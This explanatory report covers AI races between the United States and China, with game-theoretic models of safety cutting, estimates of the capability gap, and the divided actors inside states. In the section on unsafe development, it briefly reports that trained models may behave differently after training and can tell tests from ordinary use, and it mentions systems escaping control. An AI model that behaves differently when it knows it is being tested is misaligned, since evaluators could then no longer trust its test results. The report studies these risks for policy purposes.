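# AI races between major powers: the risk to safety, and why states are not single actors

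## What an AI race between states is and how it could harm safety

In an AI race between states, each country gains by reaching some AI capability before the other, and adjusts its pace to the other's. In current debate the two countries are nearly always the United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Researchers and some executives of leading AI companies worry that the race pushes both countries to neglect safety investment, which is the time, money, staff or delay that goes into making an AI system less likely to cause serious harm.

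The worry is that each side in a race does less safety work than it would without a rival, because being first is valuable and safety work takes time and computing power that could go into being first. Nobody can observe how much safety work each side would do without the rivalry. A country might do little because its officials think the danger is small, or because its companies are competing with one another for customers. According to the race argument, foreign rivalry reduces the amount further.

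Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the prize in an AI race as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence that would give the winner a national advantage no rival could match. AGI is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Some analysts doubt that the prize is so large, because they expect spying to erase any advantage quickly or new ideas to move slowly through procurement and production. If they are right, states have less reason to hurry, but a government that still expects a large advantage will hurry anyway.

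Safety work may also set a developer back against its rivals less than one would expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American releases, so later American releases would slow them down too. If that learning is worth about six months of progress, an American developer that holds back a finished model for six months of testing might leave the balance roughly where it was. Some safety work also pays for itself, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask.

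### Unsafe development, hasty military use and war

People who warn about an AI race often have different dangers in mind. One is that hurried developers could build a system that does serious damage by accident, or that nobody can control. Another is that armed services could put AI into weapons or command systems before they understand how it fails. The race could also provoke a war, even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

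Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, categorize the risks a little differently. They count losing the race as a separate danger and treat military automation as one of the ways a race leads to war. Their concern about loss of control starts with how developers train AI. Training rewards a system's behavior, but the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Careful developers would need time to work on these problems, and in a race, taking that time risks falling behind.

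Rendall and colleagues worry that states might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker power that is losing ground might find the idea attractive. War could also come from a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and arm in response. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to strike early. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a state would strike early. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both rivals have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other's data centres would be a desperate act.

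Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A government that threatened to bomb a reckless foreign AI project might make an accident less likely and a war more likely. The argument about safety investment mainly concerns unsafe development, though it also applies to military use when an armed service skips testing to field a system sooner. War has causes that more testing would not remove.

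### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to show how two sensible governments could end up with too little safety. It is named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the AI race version, countries A and B each choose between being careful and hurrying. The numbers below are invented and only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

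| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state B is careful, state A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or ill-informed.

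A promise to be careful does not help unless each side can check that the other keeps it. David Sacks, who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, made this objection to a slowdown in September 2026. Contrasting AI with nuclear arms control, he said, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Chatham House also sees an obstacle on the Chinese side, since effective checks would probably require giving outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, which the Chinese government will not accept.

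The result depends heavily on the ranking. If hurrying is so dangerous that the winner would probably suffer a disaster along with everyone else, each 4 becomes a 2. A country that expects its rival to be careful then does best by being careful too, but one that expects its rival to hurry still hurries. It is stable for both countries to be careful or for both to hurry, and which outcome occurs depends on what each side believes about the other. A good part of the disagreement over AI races is about which of these two games governments are playing.

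The table also leaves out time and degree. Real governments choose repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did last year. They can also choose a little more safety or a little less, and the basic mathematical model of an AI race allows for this by treating the level of safety as continuous.

### Who bears the harm

Much of the harm from an AI accident would be an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a precaution costs a country $10 billion in lost time and prevents $100 billion of expected damage around the world, $8 billion of it at home. The world as a whole gains $90 billion from the precaution, but a government that counts only its own losses skips it because it would lose $10 billion to prevent $8 billion of damage.

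Even without a rival, as in that example, a country would spend less on safety than would be best for the world. Rivalry lowers its spending further. Ending the rivalry would remove only this further shortfall, so the first needs a different remedy.

Despite the externality, each government has a selfish reason to guard against the very worst accidents, because a system that escaped all control would also harm the country that built it. But about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China and have no say in how either country weighs the risk.

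### Treating a state as one decision-maker

In the payoff table, each country is a single player with a single set of aims. Analysts have good reasons to make this unitary-actor assumption. They can solve a game with two players and two choices on paper, while a game with dozens of players may have no clear solution. Outsiders also see little of the arguments inside a government, especially China's. And on some matters a state does act as a single player. A treaty it ratifies, for example, binds the whole country, including the ministries that opposed it.

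What drops out is the question of who decides. The main kinds of actor inside a state are:

- National leaders, who answer for growth, security and prestige all at once, and who may care most about the next few years.
- Ministries, each of which sees the part of the problem that it handles. In September 2026, as the Associated Press reported, China's minister of state security warned of AI's threat to political security and critical infrastructure, while the foreign ministry attacked an American executive's call for a slowdown as fearmongering.
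- Armed services, which want systems that give them an edge but also have to trust those systems in battle.
- Regulators and testing bodies, whose influence depends on the powers and staff that others give them.
- Subnational units, such as US states and Chinese provinces and cities, which can write rules or court AI companies on their own account.
- Companies, which build the models and the chips.

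Companies matter most for the safety argument because, as Chatham House observes, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI development outside China's state-directed laboratories. Those firms also disagree with one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the US government to keep its export controls on advanced chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia has generally favoured some sales to China.

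The table is harder to interpret when each state is treated as many actors instead of one. An outcome worth 4 to a company may be worth 1 to the people who live with the consequences. A country can speed up AI development without any leader having chosen to, because its firms are competing for the same customers. A leader can also promise other countries caution and fail to secure it at home. People who already wanted to move fast can use a foreign rival to justify it. American AI companies have invoked competition with China while moving ahead at full speed, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But the same divisions also give cautious officials in one country someone to talk to in the other.

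### How far ahead the United States is

The American and Chinese governments both say they want to lead in AI and that humans should stay in control of it. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2023 proposal for global AI governance called for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. People disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence in particular, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be.

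American companies have the best models. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores on the Intelligence Index, in which the firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models somewhat relative to others, so the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of tests.

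Points are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into time by asking how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware reports a newer Epoch comparison, between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, that puts the lag at six to seven months. It also cites estimates that the lag may grow to nine months.

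The US government is on one side of the race, but its own tests give figures close to Epoch's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that newer Chinese model, released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI used the record of which models solve which tasks to estimate statistically both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model.

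Other measures make the gap look tiny. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on rankings from the evaluator Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of coding. But British and American government testers then found the model well below the frontier on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) carried an analyst's estimate that the lead had shrunk to 3 per cent. That figure compares scores on one test, LiveBench, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1.

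CAISI's results suggest why such figures mislead. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. A test cannot show how far apart two models are when both get nearly everything right, and developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Models that anyone can download, Chinese or not, trailed the best closed models by four to six months on public tests and by eight to 10 months on private ones.

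All these comparisons use publicly available models. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for that reason. The best estimate for late 2026 is probably a lead of six to nine months in public models and somewhat more in unreleased ones. The lead might be larger if Chinese developers could not use distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should produce a lead of about 13 months by one estimate that ChinaTalk cites. Distillation cuts that lead by about half.

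Sacks also put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down by the length of their lead and no more before Chinese projects overtake them. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She concludes that fear of losing shapes the debate more than the measured gap does. If she is right, a larger lead would not by itself result in more safety work.

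There is little direct evidence that foreign rivalry has made anyone cut a safety step, because people make these decisions in private and have reasons to misrepresent their motives. Researchers therefore use several kinds of indirect evidence. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to too little safety, while experiments and war games show how people behave in simulated races. Surveys record what experts expect. Archives from past arms races show how governments with internal divisions behaved under pressure, and the workings of the American and Chinese governments show who could slow a programme today. Release dates, company safety policies and government orders show what people did about safety, but seldom why. Talks between the two governments show how much restraint they have agreed on so far.

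## The basic model of a race in which rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model of an AI race, and several later models build on it. The competitors in the model are teams, which could be companies or countries.

### How a team wins and what it gets

Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that picks a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5.

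The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's safety level makes no difference because the loser never finishes. In this example the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

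Enmity is the ratio of what a team loses by coming second to what it loses in a disaster. Suppose a government values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. Compared with winning, it loses 1 by coming second and 10 in a disaster, so its enmity is 0.1. If it comes to fear disaster more, its enmity falls, even if it likes its rival no better.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

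### Lead divided by enmity

Suppose two teams are racing, each knows how capable both are, and the leader is ahead in capability by L. The leader can take some precautions and still finish first, but if it takes too many, the team behind will cut its own safety and overtake it.

If the leader picks safety s, the laggard can only win by going lower than the leader by more than the lead, so its safety must be just under s − L. A safe win pays 1, so winning this way is worth about s − L to the laggard. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if

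s − L > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L/e.

The leader will not set its safety above L/e, because it would then lose the race. It also has no reason to go below L/e, because that would add risk when it is already winning. Its safety is therefore the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule with a shorter justification.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader were more careful, the laggard would overtake it. For example, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while staying behind would be worth only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When the leader's safety is 0.25, winning and staying behind are both worth 0.05 to the laggard, so it has nothing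 to gain by overtaking.

The laggard affects the outcome even though it doesn't win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same rule from a more general model and also calculates the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.05 in this example. The laggard takes almost no precautions and its score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it became any more careful.

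The model doesn't specify a timescale, but its units can be read as time. Suppose complete safety would take a year longer than no safety. A lead of six to nine months, roughly the American lead in public AI models, would then be 0.5 to 0.75 units. With an enmity of 0.8, the risk of disaster would be between 6 and 38 per cent. If complete safety took three years longer, the same lead would leave a risk of 69 to 79 per cent. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take for a frontier model, so knowing the size of the lead isn't enough to tell how much caution it allows.

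### The average risk, and what changes it

Armstrong and colleagues average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random from an even spread. If capabilities run from 0 to 1, the average lead between two teams is one-third. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so average safety is also one-third and the average risk is two-thirds.

With an enmity of 0.5, safety is twice the lead until it reaches 1. A quarter of races have a lead above 0.5 and carry no risk. Average safety across all races is 7/12, so the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The paper does not print 2/3 or 5/12, but its general formula gives both. The other percentages given below for this model also come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas, which it plots as curves.

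Halving enmity in this way cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a promise by AI companies to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less and the losers get some benefit from the donations, so it matters less who comes first. If companies pledge half their profits and see the donated money as a loss 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Governments would need an equivalent, perhaps a believable promise to share the gains.

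The risk also depends on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole difference between the most and least capable teams possible. When they range from 0 to 5, cutting corners helps much less. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities range up to 1, 42 per cent if they range up to 2 and 19 per cent if they range up to 5. If capability hardly matters, teams take no precautions at all. The technology largely determines how much capability matters, though "Racing to the Precipice" suggests favouring research approaches in which a team gains little by cutting corners.

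Adding teams usually increases the risk. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the second-best of five teams is likely to be closer to the leader than the second-best of two. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

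### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In this model the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table shows the risk of disaster in a two-team race for two combinations of enmity and capability range.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
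| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it cuts safety slightly, it gains a small extra chance of winning but adds risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. In both rows the extra risk outweighs the gain, so both teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 did not know their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This is less true of developers now that they can compare their models on dozens of tests.

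When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to have any chance of winning, while strong teams keep more of it. The worst outcomes then come from a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the worst outcomes come from close races, including those between two strong teams. Doubling the range of capabilities roughly halves the chance that two teams are close, but it cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter. Open information is therefore the most dangerous case in the first row, where the range is wide.

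In the second row, the danger is greater when teams know only their own capability than when information is open. Even the best possible team stops at a safety level of 0.67, because it can't see how far behind its rival is. With open information, a leader that sees a lead of 0.5 or more can choose complete safety. The paper's abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about one another, but the paper later acknowledges this exception.

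#### Adding luck

In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing for a powerful military technology, where the better performer is only more likely to win. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety. How much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning depends on what they call decisiveness. By their formula, a state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

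More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the case that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, this knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

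Luck reduces the danger more when states can see each other's capabilities than when capabilities are private. Closely matched states that can see each other's capabilities cut safety because the smallest edge might decide the race. Once luck plays a part, a small edge matters much less, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from states that suspect they are behind, and a little luck barely changes their calculation.

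Emery-Xu and his co-authors conclude that openness helps early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and can do harm near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. This conclusion depends on both states knowing how decisive the race is. They note that a state might cut safety merely because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive. Exaggerated claims that a breakthrough is close could therefore do harm even if no breakthrough is coming.

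Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If both states run dangerous tests, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take fewer precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and the two states contributing equally to the danger, safety falls by up to 45 per cent when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. This version seems closer to current AI development, in which companies behind the frontier also release models that could cause harm.

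#### Secrecy and agreements

These results don't make secrecy a good policy, because in these models each side chooses its safety once and nobody can make an agreement. Two rivals that want to slow down together have to know what the other is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of two firms, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race during development but makes its last stage less stable. Information seems more useful to governments that can still reach an agreement than to those that have given up on one.

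### When safer technology leads to more risk

A state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice. Two states each start at one of three levels of knowledge and have some chance of moving up a level in every period. Each state decides whether to deploy the technology now and, if so, which version. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win the race and the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version, if it has one, is safer because the state understands it better. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk, so both have a reason to wait, but each worries that the other will win first.

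Suppose scientists find a way to make the most capable version safer. If neither state changes its behaviour, the risk falls. But a state that had held back because the version was too dangerous may now decide to use it. Stafford and his co-authors show that this effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the benefit of the safer design.

They give an example with an enmity of 0.3 in which one state starts ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the most capable version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

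- Above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything at first. If the laggard catches up, both use a weaker and safer version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys a weaker version while the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most capable version.
- Below about 17 per cent, both states use the most capable version they have from the start.

An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes both states deploy at once. A calculation using the paper's model and numbers shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster rising from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Once both states are using their most capable versions, every further improvement makes the race safer.

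The result depends on states holding back only because of the danger, and on their knowing how large the danger is. It is less likely to apply between bitter enemies, who deploy dangerous technology anyway. The paper's real example, from 2022, is fully autonomous weapons, which it says the major military powers had refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. AI developers already release most of their models within months, so better safety techniques probably reduce the risk from ordinary AI products. The result matters more for systems that governments or companies are withholding.

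Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance until further work has made the technology much safer. This advice would be hard to follow, since a researcher would have to know roughly where a foreign government's threshold lies.

#### The frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the original model about close races. In the original, the leader's safety falls to zero as its lead disappears, whereas they find that a close race can be safer. A laggard that badly wants to win, and has a real chance with its existing technology, may deploy a version it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of their examples, deploying at this level of performance carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster for the laggard, but only 1 per cent once it has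 caught up.

A laggard that is too weak to win, or that would not much mind losing, waits instead. The race then becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. The paper warns against concluding that other countries should help the laggard, because reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap between the rivals.

The two models' results differ because they define capability differently. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, it brings speed, while in the later model it also brings an understanding of how to avoid accidents. Which model is more realistic for AI may depend on how a country catches up. A country that does its own research probably learns something about how its systems fail, and one that copies a rival's AI systems may learn less.

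The Stafford paper is a draft marked preliminary. It proves the main results for some ranges of values and relies on computer calculations for others. When there are several equilibria, it looks at the least dangerous one, so actual states could do worse. The main results still hold with more states, without the perfectly safe third level, or when a disaster hurts mainly the state that caused it.

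### A country as a single team

These models can show that sensible rivals might accept a high risk of disaster, and under what conditions. They can't show how high the risk is, because nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China, and the even spread of capabilities is an assumption made to keep the mathematics manageable. Emery-Xu and his co-authors fit several historical races to their model, including the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, but they chose those cases to illustrate the model, which is a weaker test than predicting cases they had not picked.

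Some of the model's assumptions may make the race look worse than it is. In the original model, every precaution slows a team down, even one that customers want. Each race also happens only once, so no team can later reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give states a choice between racing and pausing, and find that pausing can serve a state's own interest if it is worried enough about losing control of AI.

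All the models built for states also treat each state as one player. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling what happens within a state, by allowing for different kinds of government. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. But in their model each government still has a single view of how bad a disaster would be and sets the country's level of safety by itself.

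In practice, American companies largely decide how safe American AI is, and the closest rival to a leading American company is often another American company. With several rivals, the leader still has to keep its safety low enough that none of them wants to overtake, so the rival with the smallest lead-to-enmity ratio sets the limit. Suppose a domestic rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8. Both ratios are 0.25, so the leader would be no more careful if the foreign rival dropped out. A national safety floor could restrain the domestic rival but not the foreign one.

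It is also unclear whose enmity belongs in the formula. The leader's safety level depends on how much the laggard minds losing, but people in the laggard's country may disagree about that. A company may care mainly about losing customers and a defence ministry about losing a war, and officials in past arms races disagreed about how bad a rival's success would be. With a lead of 0.2, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8 if an official with an enmity of 0.25 made the laggard's decisions, but only 0.25 if that official's enmity were 0.8. The models don't show which official would decide.

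## When self-interest slows a race and when it does not

In the basic model, each team picks its level of safety once, without seeing what its rival does. Newer models let rivals pause, watch each other or decide when to deploy. In two of them, fear of a shared disaster can make selfish rivals slow down, but in another, the size of the disaster doesn't affect anyone's decision.

### Rivals who can watch each other

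In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The world can safely handle capability up to a threshold, which rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. They add in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

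In the cooperative equilibrium, two tied firms race while they are below the threshold, since that carries no risk, and advance at the speed of safety progress once they reach it. If they are a little above the threshold, both pause until safety progress catches up. If they are far above it, both race. Pausing would not help much, because their existing systems would stay dangerous during the pause, and they would give up a lot of growth. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

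Whether this restraint can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as a single disaster rate and compare it with two costs:

- If the danger is smaller than the growth in profit that a firm gives up when both slow down, lasting joint restraint is impossible.
- If it is larger than that but smaller than the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable.
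- If it is larger than both, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

The two costs are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, where g is the speed of safety progress, and a and b are the effects of a firm's own capability and its rival's capability on the firm's profit. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, so the costs are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, between the two costs.

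In that example, one firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the threshold. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, they are worth 0.340. If the rival instead slows down after catching up, they are worth 0.370, by the paper's formulas. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same.

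States have more reason to slow down when safety research progresses faster, when the danger is greater, and when they are more patient. Governments may not be very patient, since a president who faces an election in two years may care little about a disaster five years away.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead. Restraint can last despite this delay if the danger is above both costs, but if the danger falls between them, the delay must be short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

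States may care more than firms about their relative position. If they do, b is close to a in the model, and the first cost falls almost to zero because two rivals that slow down together lose almost nothing relative to each other. The second cost stays the same. A contest over relative power therefore makes joint restraint possible even when the danger is small, but joint racing also remains stable.

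### A choice between pausing and racing

Roussel and colleagues model two states that want to build superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but if a racing state wins, its system causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time. They base that figure on expert surveys in which estimates differ widely. A state that pauses takes no such risk and loses time but stays in the race, and luck partly decides who wins. When the winner takes everything, a state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −C, whoever causes it.

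Suppose the two states are equally capable and luck plays a small part. By the paper's formulas, if C is above about 1.6, each state prefers to pause when the other pauses. If C is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even when the other races. Between those values, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes.

If C is 2 and both states pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins 82 per cent of the time, but the added risk lowers its expected payoff to 0.45, so it does better to keep pausing. When luck matters twice as much, the two cut-offs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives a smaller advantage.

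The basic model already allows a disaster to be much worse than losing, through low enmity (a C of 2 is the same as an enmity of one-third), although Roussel and his co-authors describe this as one way their model departs from it. A bigger difference is that states in the newer model can't cut safety just a little. If they could, a small cut would raise the chance of winning while adding little risk, and a calculation with the same numbers shows that a complete pause would be stable only if C were above 4. A moratorium would therefore be easier to keep if it drew a clear line between pausing and racing, and if each side could detect small violations.

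The paper also argues that governments are coming to see the loss of control as more harmful. It cites opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that either government considers a disaster as bad as the model requires. The paper also cites Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely.

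### Why a worse disaster might not slow anyone down

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is about two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy bears some loss by doing so, and it wins the whole prize if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. A state that deploys it loses 1 by doing so and gains a prize worth 8 if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, each state loses 10, whichever one deployed it. The expected payoff from deploying is half of 8, minus half of 10, minus 1, which is −2. If the state lets its rival deploy instead, its expected payoff is minus half of 10, which is −5. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

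The expected loss from the disaster is 5 in both cases, so it cancels out. The state deploys first whenever the prize is worth more than 2, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment is worthwhile on its own merits only if the prize is worth more than 12, or more than 22 if the disaster would cause a loss of 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 2 to 12, the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

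He concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by serving as a warning. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, such a disaster could raise C and make a pause easier to keep.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, and another is sharing the prize. In the example, a state guaranteed about 45 per cent of the prize for coming second would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together.

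*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race to build AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and beyond a critical number they keep racing despite the expected loss. Dziuda explains, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

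But in this model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms may benefit. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. For a country, such a commitment would have to survive changes of leadership and bind the companies that do the work.

When firms have more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical number, the risk of disaster falls because firms can increase both safety and speed. Cutting every developer's computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. This result doesn't settle the effect of US export controls, which limit computing power mainly on one side.

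### Whether the rival would also wait

Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, but leaves out a third possibility, in which neither deploys and each gets 0. In the example, a state whose rival is waiting gets 0 if it waits and −2 if it deploys, so it waits. If its rival is about to deploy, it gets −2 by going first and −5 by waiting, so it deploys. In the "suicide region", each state would therefore rather wait if it could count on the other to do the same. A worse disaster widens the range in which fear leads to deployment, and also the range in which both states could hold back.

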